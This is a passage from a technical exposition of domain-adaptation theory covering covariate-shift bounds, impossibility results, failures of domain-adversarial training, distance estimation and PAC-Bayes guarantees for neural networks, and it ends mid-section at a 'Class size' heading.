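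**An invariant subset** of the features may exist even when covariate shift fails for the full set. With both the tax and the cough suppressant, smoking alone still separates D from the disease. Magliacane and colleagues distinguish two biases that can arise when predicting from a subset A of the features. The *transfer bias* comes from applying the source's relation between A and the label to the target, and the *incomplete-information bias* comes from ignoring the features outside A. A separating set has no transfer bias but may have a large incomplete-information bias. When the shift is small, a user may do better by keeping all the features and accepting some transfer bias.

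Magliacane and colleagues also state that with a separating set, the expected squared error is the same in both settings. This requires a further condition, because an invariant relation doesn't guarantee a zero shift gap. Suppose A contains only age, and the outcome has a variance of 1 among young people and 4 among old people. If old people make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, the best possible prediction from age has an expected squared error of 1.3 in the source and 2.5 in the target. The errors are equal if the distribution of A does not change, or if the outcome has the same variance at every value of A.

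**Small λ** is partly an assumption about the hypothesis class, so a causal graph alone cannot justify it. Under a graph that implies covariate shift, λ is small only if the class contains a model close to the true relation and the labels contain little noise. If noise makes a 10% error unavoidable in both settings, λ is at least 0.2. λ can also be small when the label mechanism has changed. A new eligibility rule for food stamps that alters the outcome for 1% of households adds at most 0.01 to λ.

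### A class that is too poor

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example in which covariate shift holds but λ is close to its maximum. Every odd hundredth has the label 0, every even hundredth has the label 1, and the class contains only cut-off rules. The source consists of odd hundredths and the target of even hundredths, so the class contains a perfect rule for each ("always 0" and "always 1"). However, no cut-off separates odd from even hundredths. The smallest sum of the two errors is 0.98, and any rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least 98% of target inputs. With a finer grid, these figures approach 1 and the distance approaches 0.

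Adding the parity rule to the class lowers λ to 0 but, as before, raises the discrepancy to 1, so the bound is still vacuous.

This affects a proposal by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They replace λ with the labelling term of Theorem 1 but keep a distance based on disagreements within the class. The labelling term is zero under covariate shift, so they conclude that a low source error and similar inputs are enough for a low target error. They state the result for any hypothesis class, but it fails in the example above, where the rule "always 0" has a target error of 100% and the right-hand side of their bound is 0.02. The bound holds if the class contains the labelling functions. In the example, the class would then include the parity rule, and the distance would be 1.

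### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that a learner given a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample is not guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, whatever algorithm it uses, if only the distance is small or only λ is small.

Both proofs construct two targets that look identical to the learner but have opposite labels. Any classifier that is right about an input in one target is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. For any learner, one of the two targets therefore gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

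They use the odd and even points again to show that *a small distance is not enough*. The source points are all labeled 0, and the target points are either all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the two distributions have no points in common, and the discrepancy is only 0.02 when the points are multiples of 0.01. But λ is 0 if the target labels are all 0 and 0.98 if they are all 1, and the learner cannot tell which case it faces.

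To show that *a small λ is not enough*, they put the target in a small part of the source's range. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and the label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. There, source and target points alternate like the odd and even hundredths, so the target labels could again be all 1 or all 0 without violating covariate shift. The class contains the rules that predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. If the target labels are all 1, the rule "always 1" is wrong only on the 2% of source inputs between 0.97 and 0.99. If they are all 0, the rule that predicts 1 below 0.97 is wrong only on the 1% of source inputs above 0.99. So λ is at most 0.02 in either case, but the discrepancy is about 0.99. In each case some rule does well on both source and target, but the data do not determine which rule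 it is.

The same construction shows that re-weighting the source sample to resemble the target can increase the target error. Ordinary training chooses the cut-off at 0.97, which has a source error of 1%, and so predicts 0 throughout the target. Re-weighting emphasises the source points above 0.99, which all have the label 1, so training then predicts 1 throughout the target. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0.

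If the distance and λ are both small, then by Theorem 2 the learner needs only to train on the source, and also assuming covariate shift gives no further benefit.

These are worst-case results, and labels that alternate between neighbouring points are rare in practice. Assuming that similar inputs usually have the same label rules out the odd-and-even labelling. But the assumption helps only for target inputs close to source examples. For a target far from all of them, both labellings can be smooth, and the learner again cannot choose between them. Overlap helps only if the source sample contains enough of the relevant inputs. If the even points had a total probability of one in a million in the source, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

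Another option is to let the algorithm decline to answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, designed algorithms that test the unlabelled target inputs first. One takes products of the features, up to some number of factors, and compares their averages in the source and target. If these averages differ too much, it outputs no classifier. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, the two polynomials differ by about as much in the target as in the source.

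When such an algorithm outputs a classifier, the target error is at most a constant times λ, plus a small allowance. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the test must pass, even though some labels may have changed. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, and its guarantee still contains λ.

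### Domain-adversarial training

If the distance between the inputs is large, a designer can try to compute new features for which it is small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, based a popular method on this idea. Their network has three parts:

- A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, its features.
- A label predictor learns to predict source labels from the features.
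- A domain classifier learns to tell from the features whether an input came from the source or the target, which requires no target labels.

Training adjusts the feature extractor so that the label predictor does well and the domain classifier does badly. A *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain classifier makes the classifier do badly. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal that comes back by −1, so an adjustment to the extractor that would have helped the domain classifier hinders it instead.

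If this works, the source error is low and the domain classifier does no better than guessing, which suggests that the distance is small too. But the objective doesn't include λ. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that the target error can be low only if some classifier does well in both settings. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper on the method, uses covariate shift to argue that matching the features will make accuracy equal in both settings. The argument can fail because covariate shift may hold for the inputs but not for the features. When several inputs have the same features, the label's distribution given those features is an average over the inputs, and the source and target may weight those inputs differently.

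The method often helps in practice. In a demonstration by Ganin and colleagues, the source was a pair of interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the target was the same pair rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while the adversarial network misclassified none. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites results for handwritten digits, where the target images have random photographs blended into them. Target accuracy was above 55% after ordinary training on the source, above 80% with unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels. Some features must therefore predict the digit well in both settings, even though the images do not overlap.

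#### A perfect match with a target error of 100%

Zhao and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example in which the method's objective is perfectly satisfied and every target prediction is wrong:

- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x > −1/2.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x < 3/2.

The rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct in both settings, so λ is 0 for a class that includes it. Let the feature be z = x + 1 for source inputs and z = x − 1 for target inputs. This is a single function of x, since source inputs are negative and target inputs are positive. In both settings z is uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between its two distributions is zero.

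But the labels now conflict. The source input −0.2 has label 1 and the target input 1.8 has label 0, though both have z = 0.8. In general, the source label is 1 when z is above 1/2, and the target label is 1 when z is below 1/2. Any prediction based on z is therefore right in one setting and wrong in the other, so the two errors add up to 1, and a classifier with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1. Theorem 2 still holds, but λ for models based on z is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

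If z = 2 − x for target inputs instead, the two distributions still match, but the labels now agree and the target error is 0. Both features have a source error of 0 and a distance of 0, so the training objective does not favor either one.

#### Different label frequencies

In that example, half the labels are 1 in both settings. If the label frequencies differ, a perfect match makes errors unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues prove that

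ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The proof starts from the fact that the distributions of predictions cannot be further apart than the distributions of features. In each setting, the distance between the predicted and true label frequencies is at most the square root of the error. The triangle inequality then gives d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(features) + √ε_S(h) + √ε_T(h), and the lower bound follows.

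Suppose that 50% of source labels and 10% of target labels are 1, and that the features have the same distribution in both settings. The formula gives a lower bound of 7.3% on the sum of the source and target errors, but a simple count gives 40%. Because the features match, a classifier predicts 1 equally often in both settings. If it predicts 1 for 50% of inputs, it is wrong on at least 40% of target inputs. If it predicts 1 for 10% of inputs, it is wrong on at least 40% of source inputs. For any proportion in between, the minimum source and target errors add up to 40%.

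The lower bound cannot show that a match is safe. Zhao and colleagues note that the bound is 0 in their one-dimensional example, even though the errors add up to 1.

They also trained adversarial networks on three sets of digit images with different digit frequencies. In four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although the curves alone don't establish that label frequencies caused the decline. Johansson and colleagues varied the frequencies directly, using the same digit collection as source and target but removing more and more digits from the target. Ordinary training should do well here, since the source covers everything in the target, yet the adversarial networks became steadily worse as the frequencies diverged. When the target had photographic backgrounds, adversarial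 training helped if the frequencies differed only slightly, but did no better than ordinary training once they differed enough.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the features within each class instead. This allows class frequencies to differ, but it requires the user to assume something about target labels they do not have.

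#### Lost information

Johansson and colleagues trace the problem to features that discard information. In their example, each input is a point in a square, and its label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points lie in the other two. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in the source and target. Each also predicts the source label perfectly, because a source point is in the upper half exactly when it is in the left half. As before, the training objective is the same for a model that keeps only the vertical coordinate and one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate, but the first has a target error of 0 and the second has a target error of 1.

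They prove that restricting models to a given set of features either lowers the distance or leaves it unchanged, and either raises λ or leaves it unchanged. An algorithm that reduces the observable distance may therefore raise λ, which cannot be observed, by more than it lowers the distance.

Their alternative bound separates the two effects by adding a weighted source error, a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source, and an *information loss*. The information loss is the extra target error caused by the same features going with different labels in the two settings. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, the first two terms are 0 and the information loss is 1. Under covariate shift, the information loss is always 0 if the inputs can be reconstructed exactly from the features. Otherwise, the user cannot observe it. Features that allow exact reconstruction,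 however, cannot create overlap where the inputs had none.

In the digit experiments, however, the adversarial features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits. When Johansson and colleagues kept those features and refitted only the final classifier with target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The main problem seems to have been that the classifier that worked for the source mapped target features to the wrong digits.

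### What tests can detect

With labelled data from several settings, a user can check whether the relation between some features and the label is invariant across them. Even if it is, the relation may not hold in the target, because the earlier settings may not have varied in the relevant way.

Magliacane and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₃. The source settings differ only in a factor that acts on X₁, such as the dose of a drug. The relation between the label and the pair (X₁, X₃) is the same in every source setting, so it passes the test. The target, however, also involves an intervention on X₃, which changes that relation but not the relation between the label and X₁ alone.

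Their method does not assume that invariance across sources extends to the target. It tests for independence among the variables, using the target data for every test that does not involve the label. An automatic theorem prover then checks whether the results imply that a given set of features separates D from the label. If no set passes this check, the method makes no prediction. The method still assumes that D does not act directly on the label, which they call a strong assumption. The data can sometimes support even this assumption. For example, if an effect of the label is independent of D given suitable variables that the label does not influence, then D cannot act directly on the label, provided that the graph accounts for all the independences in the data.

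The empirical results are mixed. In simulations with large interventions and 1,000 samples per setting, the method gave an answer in 121 of 200 cases and did better than ordinary feature selection in those. It seemed to do worse with small shifts. On blood measurements from mice with different genes disabled, it abstained in 170 of 1,000 tasks and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. These datasets had only about ten mice for each disabled gene.

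Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, that a model that is optimal in every setting must be optimal in all the training settings, which labelled data can check. The further conditions that would guarantee success in unseen settings are impossible to verify with only a few training settings. Tests across settings are therefore more useful for ruling out models than for confirming that they will work in new settings.

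*Stress tests* change a part of the input that should not matter and check whether the prediction changes. For instance, a model that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful should perhaps give the same answer if "great shoes" becomes "bad shoes". *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute, such as sentiment, if changing the attribute with all else fixed never changes the prediction.

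Producing altered versions of every input is hard, so they derive statistical conditions that an invariant model must meet on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on the causal graph. If the text causes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and a hidden confounder links the label to the attribute, predictions must be independent of the attribute. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, predictions must be independent of the attribute among cases with the same label.

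Using the wrong condition can do harm. In one experiment on Amazon reviews, the label was the product category, which influences the text. Training that enforced the condition for the opposite causal direction made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment. With the correct condition, models were less sensitive and more robust when the association between sentiment and label changed, though somewhat less accurate on the original distribution. In the helpfulness task, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of training cases. When they agreed in 80% of test cases, an ordinary model did worse than chance.

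A model can meet the statistical condition without being counterfactually invariant, and even invariance gives only a limited guarantee. Veitch and colleagues assume that the causal graph and the label frequencies stay the same, and that only the non-causal association between attribute and label changes. Under further conditions, the best invariant model for the source is also the best one for the target. This result identifies the best invariant model but does not bound its target error. If the attribute affects the label in every setting, a model that ignores the attribute may also perform worse than one that uses it.

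Neither kind of test can rule out a change in the label mechanism that first occurs in the target. A model of food-stamp eligibility could be equally accurate in ten states with the same rules, ignore every irrelevant change to an application, and still fail in an eleventh state with a different income limit. A few labels from that state would be more informative than further tests elsewhere. If the error rate had risen from 5% to 40%, the model would misclassify about eight of 20 randomly sampled households there instead of about one.

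## Estimating the terms from samples

A user who assumes that λ is small must still estimate the source error and the distance. The source error is easy to estimate by counting the model's mistakes on labelled source examples that were not used to train or choose the model. With 1,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true source error at 3.9 percentage points above the observed error, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.2 points. The distance is much harder to estimate because it is a maximum over every pair of models in the class.

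### Turning a classifier's error into a distance

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance with a domain classifier like the one in domain-adversarial training. The procedure needs no real labels:

1. Give every source input the label 0 and every target input the label 1.
2. Train a classifier to predict these labels.
3. Add its error rate on source inputs to its error rate on target inputs.
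4. Subtract the sum from 1.

If the domain classifier is wrong on 20% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, the estimate is 1 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5. A classifier that guesses at random gives an estimate of 0, and a perfect one gives 1. The classifier in the example labels 20% of source inputs and 70% of target inputs as target, so the two distributions differ by 0.5 in how often an input falls in the region it labels as target. Finding the region where the distributions differ most is therefore the same as finding the domain classifier with the smallest sum of error rates. Doubling the result gives a divergence in the form Ben-David and colleagues use.

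For the discrepancy, the region has to be one where two models from H disagree. Ben-David and colleagues took the domain classifier from H. This is simpler, because any training algorithm for H will do, but it estimates the H-divergence instead. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, search for the pair of models directly when the models are neural networks. They train two networks to disagree on target inputs and agree on source inputs, then swap the roles of source and target and keep the larger result. If the user has already chosen a model, only the other network needs training. With three or more labels there are several ways to disagree, so they train the other network to predict the label that the user's model ranks second.

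### Why the estimate is too low

A valid upper bound on the target error needs a distance estimate at least as large as the true distance. A domain classifier errs toward underestimating the distance, because it finds one region where the distributions differ, while the true distance is the maximum difference over all such regions. A badly trained classifier therefore produces a smaller distance and a more reassuring bound.

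The error in the estimated distance can be as large as the distance itself. When H contains the cut-off rules and the parity rule, the discrepancy between the odd and even hundredths is 1, but a training run that overlooked the parity rule would give an estimate of 0.02. Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, even for linear classifiers, so in practice people minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors and hope the result is close.

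Choosing the domain classifier from H can lower the estimate further. Suppose the source inputs lie between 1/3 and 2/3, while half the target inputs lie below 1/3 and half above 2/3. The best single cut-off gives a distance of 0.5. But the rules with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 disagree on every source input and no target input, so the discrepancy is 1.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first provably efficient tests of a localised discrepancy, measured relative to one fixed classifier. The results cover classes such as constant-depth circuits and low-dimensional convex sets, but not the networks that people use on images.

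### How many inputs the theorem requires

Sampling error can also raise the estimated distance, because a flexible classifier can separate the samples by accidental differences between them. A linear classifier with 1,600 features can separate almost any 800 source inputs from any 800 target inputs, so the estimated distance is 1 even if both samples come from the same distribution and the true distance is 0.

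The user could measure the domain classifier's error on fresh inputs to avoid this. That gives an accurate figure for the region the classifier found, but another region may still differ more. To get an upper bound, Theorem 2 has to allow for sampling error in every region at once. It adds

4 √( (2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ )

where d is the VC dimension of H, m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For d = 1,601, m′ = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the numerator is about 29,495. Dividing by 5,000 gives 5.9, whose square root is 2.43, so the term is 9.7 and the bound is vacuous whatever the other terms are.

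| Unlabelled inputs from each distribution | Sample-size term |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 0.86 |
| 10 million | 0.29 |
| 98 million | 0.10 |

The allowance is twice as large as the proof requires. The underlying lemma gives it for the whole divergence, but the theorem uses only half the divergence, so half the allowance would be enough. With that correction, the allowance is still 4.9 with 5,000 inputs, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 23 million.

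A VC dimension of 1,601 is also tiny by modern standards. The VC dimension of common kinds of neural network grows faster than the number of weights. With a VC dimension of one million, reducing the published term to 0.1 would take more than 80 billion inputs from each distribution.

These figures are what the theorem guarantees for every distribution. The actual sampling error with 5,000 inputs may be far smaller, but the theorem gives no way to tell.

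### A useless value with a useful minimum

Ben-David and colleagues did not expect their bound to give meaningful values on a dataset of ordinary size, and their experiment tested whether it could guide training. They used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, with clothing always as the target. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative, and those with four or five as positive. Each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. The features were the counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, and the models were linear classifiers, which gives the VC dimension of 1,601 used above.

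In this experiment the learner also had some labelled clothing reviews. Training minimised α times the error on the target reviews plus 1 − α times the error on the source reviews. A high α relies on a few relevant examples and risks overfitting them, while a low α relies on many examples from the wrong distribution. The bound contains a term for each risk. Without its constants and logarithms, it becomes

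√( d·(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) ) + (1 − α)·ζ

where m_T and m_S are the numbers of labelled target and source reviews, and ζ is the H-divergence estimated from a linear domain classifier.

The formula leaves out λ. Ben-David and colleagues judged it negligible here, because a classifier that gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights should work for any product. They add that estimating λ accurately would take enough target labels to make the source data unnecessary. Sicilia and colleagues estimate it for research purposes, using the smallest combined error on the samples. Estimating λ for the full distributions requires a further allowance for sampling, which typically makes the estimate larger.

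The formula was useless for predicting the error rate. For books and DVDs, ζ alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin flip, and ζ underestimates the distance that the theorem requires. But the α that minimised the formula also gave a low test error in every comparison, as the researchers varied the source product and the numbers of target and source reviews. Choosing α depends only on how the two terms change relative to each other, so any part of the bound that is the same for every α can be badly wrong without affecting the choice. The missing λ does affect the choice, because the full bound multiplies it by 1 − α. Where λ is large, leaving it out gives the source too much weight.

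The formula also predicts when source data stops being useful. If all the weight is on the target data (α = 1), moving a little to the source makes the first term fall at a rate of √(d/m_T) and the second rise at a rate of ζ. This lowers the total only if m_T is less than d/ζ². Ben-David and colleagues chose a distance of 0.715 to resemble their data, which puts the threshold at 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 labelled target examples. With more target examples than that, the formula gives its lowest value when the source is ignored, even if source data is unlimited.

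Below the threshold, the best α depends on the size of the source sample. With 1,000 target reviews, it is about 0.39 for 5,000 source reviews and 0.02 for a million. It approaches 0 as source data becomes unlimited, so 3,000 target examples would then get no weight and 3,200 would get all of it, which is hard to believe as practical advice. The experiments supported the general pattern that source data loses its value once there are enough target labels. But the threshold of 3,130 depends on the simplifications. With the theorem's own constants and logarithm, and the same distance, it would be above 300,000.

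### Computable bounds for neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of Generalization Guarantees for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Neural Networks*, asked whether any published bound could serve as a guarantee in practice. They examined 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated the full value of its bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term, usually λ or a variant of it, that nobody can estimate without target labels. Many also contain a maximum over the hypothesis class, which is intractable for neural networks and which approximations underestimate.

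#### PAC-Bayes analysis

To avoid the VC dimension, Breitholtz and Johansson used *PAC-Bayes* analysis, which bounds the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution called the *posterior*. Here the posterior is centred on the trained weights. The user must choose a second distribution over weights, the *prior*, without looking at the data used in the bound. The allowance for sampling error depends on how far the posterior is from the prior, instead of on the size of the whole class of networks.

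With no shift, one standard version holds with probability 1 − δ for any fixed γ between 0 and 1:

average error ≤ (observed error)/γ + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

Here m is the number of labelled examples and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A larger σ makes KL smaller but adds more noise to the weights, which raises the error unless networks with similar weights perform about equally well.

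For example, if σ = 0.03 and the distance between the centres is 3, the KL is 5,000. With 50,000 examples, an observed error of 5%, γ = ½ and 95% confidence, the bound is 10% + 20% = 30%, which is loose but not vacuous.

#### Adding importance weights

To account for the shift, Breitholtz and Johansson weight each source error by its density ratio, which relies on covariate shift and overlap. The PAC-Bayes bound needs a loss between 0 and 1, so they divide the weighted loss by the largest weight, apply the bound, and multiply the result by that weight. In the final bound, the weighted error replaces the observed error, and the second term is multiplied by the largest weight.

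If the largest weight in the example is 11 and the weighted error is again 5%, the bound rises from 30% to 230%. It rises because the shift has multiplied an allowance for sampling error that was tolerable without the shift, not because the model has become worse.

A *data-dependent prior* makes this allowance smaller. The user trains the network briefly on part of the source data and centres the prior on the resulting weights. Training then continues on all the source data, and the posterior is centred on the final weights. The bound may be computed only on examples that were not used to train the prior. In the example, suppose the prior uses 30% of the data and the distance between the centres falls from 3 to 0.3. KL then falls to 50, and the bound is about 13% even with 35,000 examples left.

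#### The tests

Breitholtz and Johansson compared four bounds, all in PAC-Bayes form:

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | Weights each source error by its density ratio | The largest weight multiplies the sampling allowance |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies the errors that two random networks share by the largest density ratio | It treats every shared error as if it had the largest weight |
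| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random networks disagree | It contains a term that needs target labels |
| Kernel mean distance | Adds the distance between the inputs | The distance between raw images is large for any model |

The researchers made the conditions favourable. The first task was to classify handwritten digits as below five or not, using a mix of ordinary images and images with photographic backgrounds. In the source, one in twelve zeros had a photographic background, and the share rose by a twelfth with each successive digit. The target contained the remaining images, so both kinds of image appeared for every digit in both the source and the target. The second task was to identify chest X-rays with no finding. The source was one hospital dataset plus 20% of another, and the target was the other 80% of the second dataset. In both tasks the largest density ratio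 was about 11. The researchers knew the weights from how they had mixed the data, and treated them as exact.

Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, mainly because of the allowance for sampling, especially where the density ratio multiplied it. Data-dependent priors brought some of the bounds below 1. The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks, but only because the researchers supplied target labels for its unobservable term. The importance-weighted bound was second by a small margin and was the tightest that a user could calculate.

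This result shows that useful guarantees are possible for neural networks, but it applies to a random network near the trained one rather than to the trained network. Sicilia and colleagues face a related difficulty when they combine PAC-Bayes with a distance fixed to one model. Each random network needs its own opponent, and estimating the average accurately may take more than 100 networks. They instead use a single representative network and assume that its error is close to the average on both the training and target distributions. Checking that assumption on the target distribution again requires labels from it.

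The bounds did not work as a signal for when to stop training. The bounds and the target error reached their minimums at different points, because the posterior moves further from the prior as training continues.

### Weights and overlap outside the laboratory

A user with real data has to estimate the weights, and can do so with the domain classifier if it outputs probabilities. If the two samples are the same size, an input with probability p of coming from the target gets the weight p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. When p is close to 1, a small change in p changes the weight a lot. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99, and if this is the largest weight, the allowance for sampling error roughly doubles too.

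*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) confirms that training with estimated weights is very sensitive to errors in them. It analyses an alternative that also uses a preliminary model of the labels. The excess target error, which is how much worse the learner does than the best predictor, then depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so moderate errors in both may do little harm. The paper gives the first such guarantees for finite samples, but they bound only the excess and don't certify a given model's target error.

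No estimate of the weights can help where overlap fails. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that overlap clearly fails in a popular benchmark where models are trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. They also cite a result that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even for Gaussian distributions with only slightly different means. Breitholtz (2023), in *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, concludes that the literature has no tight, computable bounds for neural networks without overlap. He proposes instead to use extra information during training, such as a box around the relevant part of an X-ray. Overlap then has to hold only for the contents of the box, which must include everything needed to predict the label.

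Another option is to use the model on only some of the inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies procedures that either certify a low error on a large enough share of target inputs or issue no certificate. Suppose a hospital wants the model to handle at least 90% of cases, with an error of at most 5% on those it handles. If 20% of target inputs are unlike anything in the source, the model must handle unfamiliar inputs in at least 10% of all cases. It could be wrong on all of them, giving an error of 11% on the handled cases. Even if the model is perfect on familiar inputs, certification is impossible at any sample size once the unfamiliar share exceeds 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%.

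Error bounds for neural networks have improved a lot for the case without a distribution shift. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds an ordinary network's error by the error of a simpler surrogate model plus the rate at which the two disagree on unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound was 17.4% for a network with a test error of 5.8%. The disagreement could also be measured on unlabelled target inputs, but the user would then need a bound on the surrogate's target error, which is the original problem.

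*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives still tighter bounds for classifiers that compare an image with its nearest neighbours, using features from a network trained on other data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best bound was 23.1% and the actual error was 20.9%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which models make more errors, the paper reports a bound of 43.0% and an actual error of 37.5%. That bound uses labelled images from ImageNet-V2 itself, so a user without target labels can't compute it.

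### A large distance for a model that may transfer well

Better estimates would not make every bound tight, because the true distance can be much larger than the shift gap. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, give an example with a type of transformer in which attention depends only on the positions of the inputs. The task is to find the smallest number in a list. The numbers are random integers from 0 to 3 in the source and from 0 to 4 in the target. The loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and the correct answer.

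The hypothesis class contains the minimum function, so λ is 0 and the discrepancy alone limits the shift gap. But any network of this kind that can calculate a minimum exactly can also calculate a maximum with different weights, so the class contains the maximum function too. Almost every long list contains both the smallest and the largest possible number, so the two functions differ by about 3 in the source and 4 in the target, and the discrepancy is at least about 1. The bound therefore allows every model in the class an extra error of 1, a quarter of the largest number in the target. Yet the minimum function makes no errors in either setting, and training may well find a function close to it. In experiments on related tasks, including running minimums and sorting, these transformers performed much better than standard ones on wider ranges of numbers.

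Fixing one of the two models in the distance to be the trained model would not help here. If the trained model is the minimum function, the other model can still be the maximum function, and the distance is still about 1. Requiring the other model to have a low source error would exclude the maximum function, whose source error is about 3.

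## Applying the bound to a causal model

The distance in the bound is a maximum over pairs of models, so removing models from the class can lower it but never raise it. Tople and colleagues remove every model that uses anything other than the label's parents. In Theorem 1, they conclude that the bound for the remaining causal models is no higher than the bound for all-features models.

### The theorem and its assumptions

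Let X_C be the parents of the label Y, H_C the class of causal models and H_A the class of all-features models. The theorem assumes that:

- the features include every parent of the label;
- the label's distribution given its parents, P(Y | X_C), is the same in the source and the target;
- the two distributions overlap, so every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source;
- H_C contains f, the best possible predictor of the label from its parents;
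- H_C is a subset of H_A;
- the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

The bounded quantity is target error minus training error, so it includes the ordinary generalisation gap as well as the shift gap. Tople and colleagues call the ordinary gap the "in-distribution" generalisation error. It is the difference between source error and training error, not the source error itself, so a model that is wrong on 30% of its training examples and 30% of fresh source examples has an in-distribution error of zero.

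The first two assumptions are closely linked. Suppose smoking and air pollution both cause lung disease, but the data contain only smoking. If the target has dirtier air, a smoker there is more likely to be ill, so P(Y | smoking) changes even though the biology is the same. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021), two of whose authors also wrote the theorem, describes knowing all the relevant features in advance as unrealistic for most applications.

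### Labels without noise

The proof is simplest when the parents determine the label exactly. Then f makes no errors on either distribution, and the error of any causal model is the rate at which it disagrees with f. The causal model and f are both in H_C, so the shift gap is at most the discrepancy distance for H_C. Adding an allowance for sampling gives the bound for causal models.

The comparison with all-features models has three parts:

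1. The discrepancy for H_C is at most the discrepancy for H_A, because every pair of causal models is also a pair of all-features models.
2. The sampling allowance for H_C is at most the allowance for H_A, for the same reason.
3. The best causal model is f in both the source and the target. The best all-features model may differ between the two, and a bound that uses both of these models as references has an extra term for their disagreement.

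Each part favours the causal class or is neutral, so the causal bound is never higher, whatever the target.

Only the third part uses causality, and that part is unnecessary. The predictor f is also in H_A, so it can serve as the reference model for all-features models too, and the extra term disappears. Mansour and colleagues cover this case for any class that contains the true labelling function. Each bound is then a discrepancy plus a sampling allowance, and the bounds differ only because one class is smaller than the other.

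The overlap assumption narrows the difference further. For example, a digit's label might depend only on its shape, while its colour matches the label in 99% of source images and 1% of target images. A model that makes no errors on the source distribution has to ignore colour, because some source digits have a colour that does not match their label. It therefore makes no errors on the target either, whether or not the learner was told which feature was causal. With finite data, the learner may well rely on colour, and restricting it to shape would help a lot. If colour matched the label in every source image, a model using all features could rely on colour completely and fail on the target, but the theorem would not apply because there would be no overlap.

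### Class size

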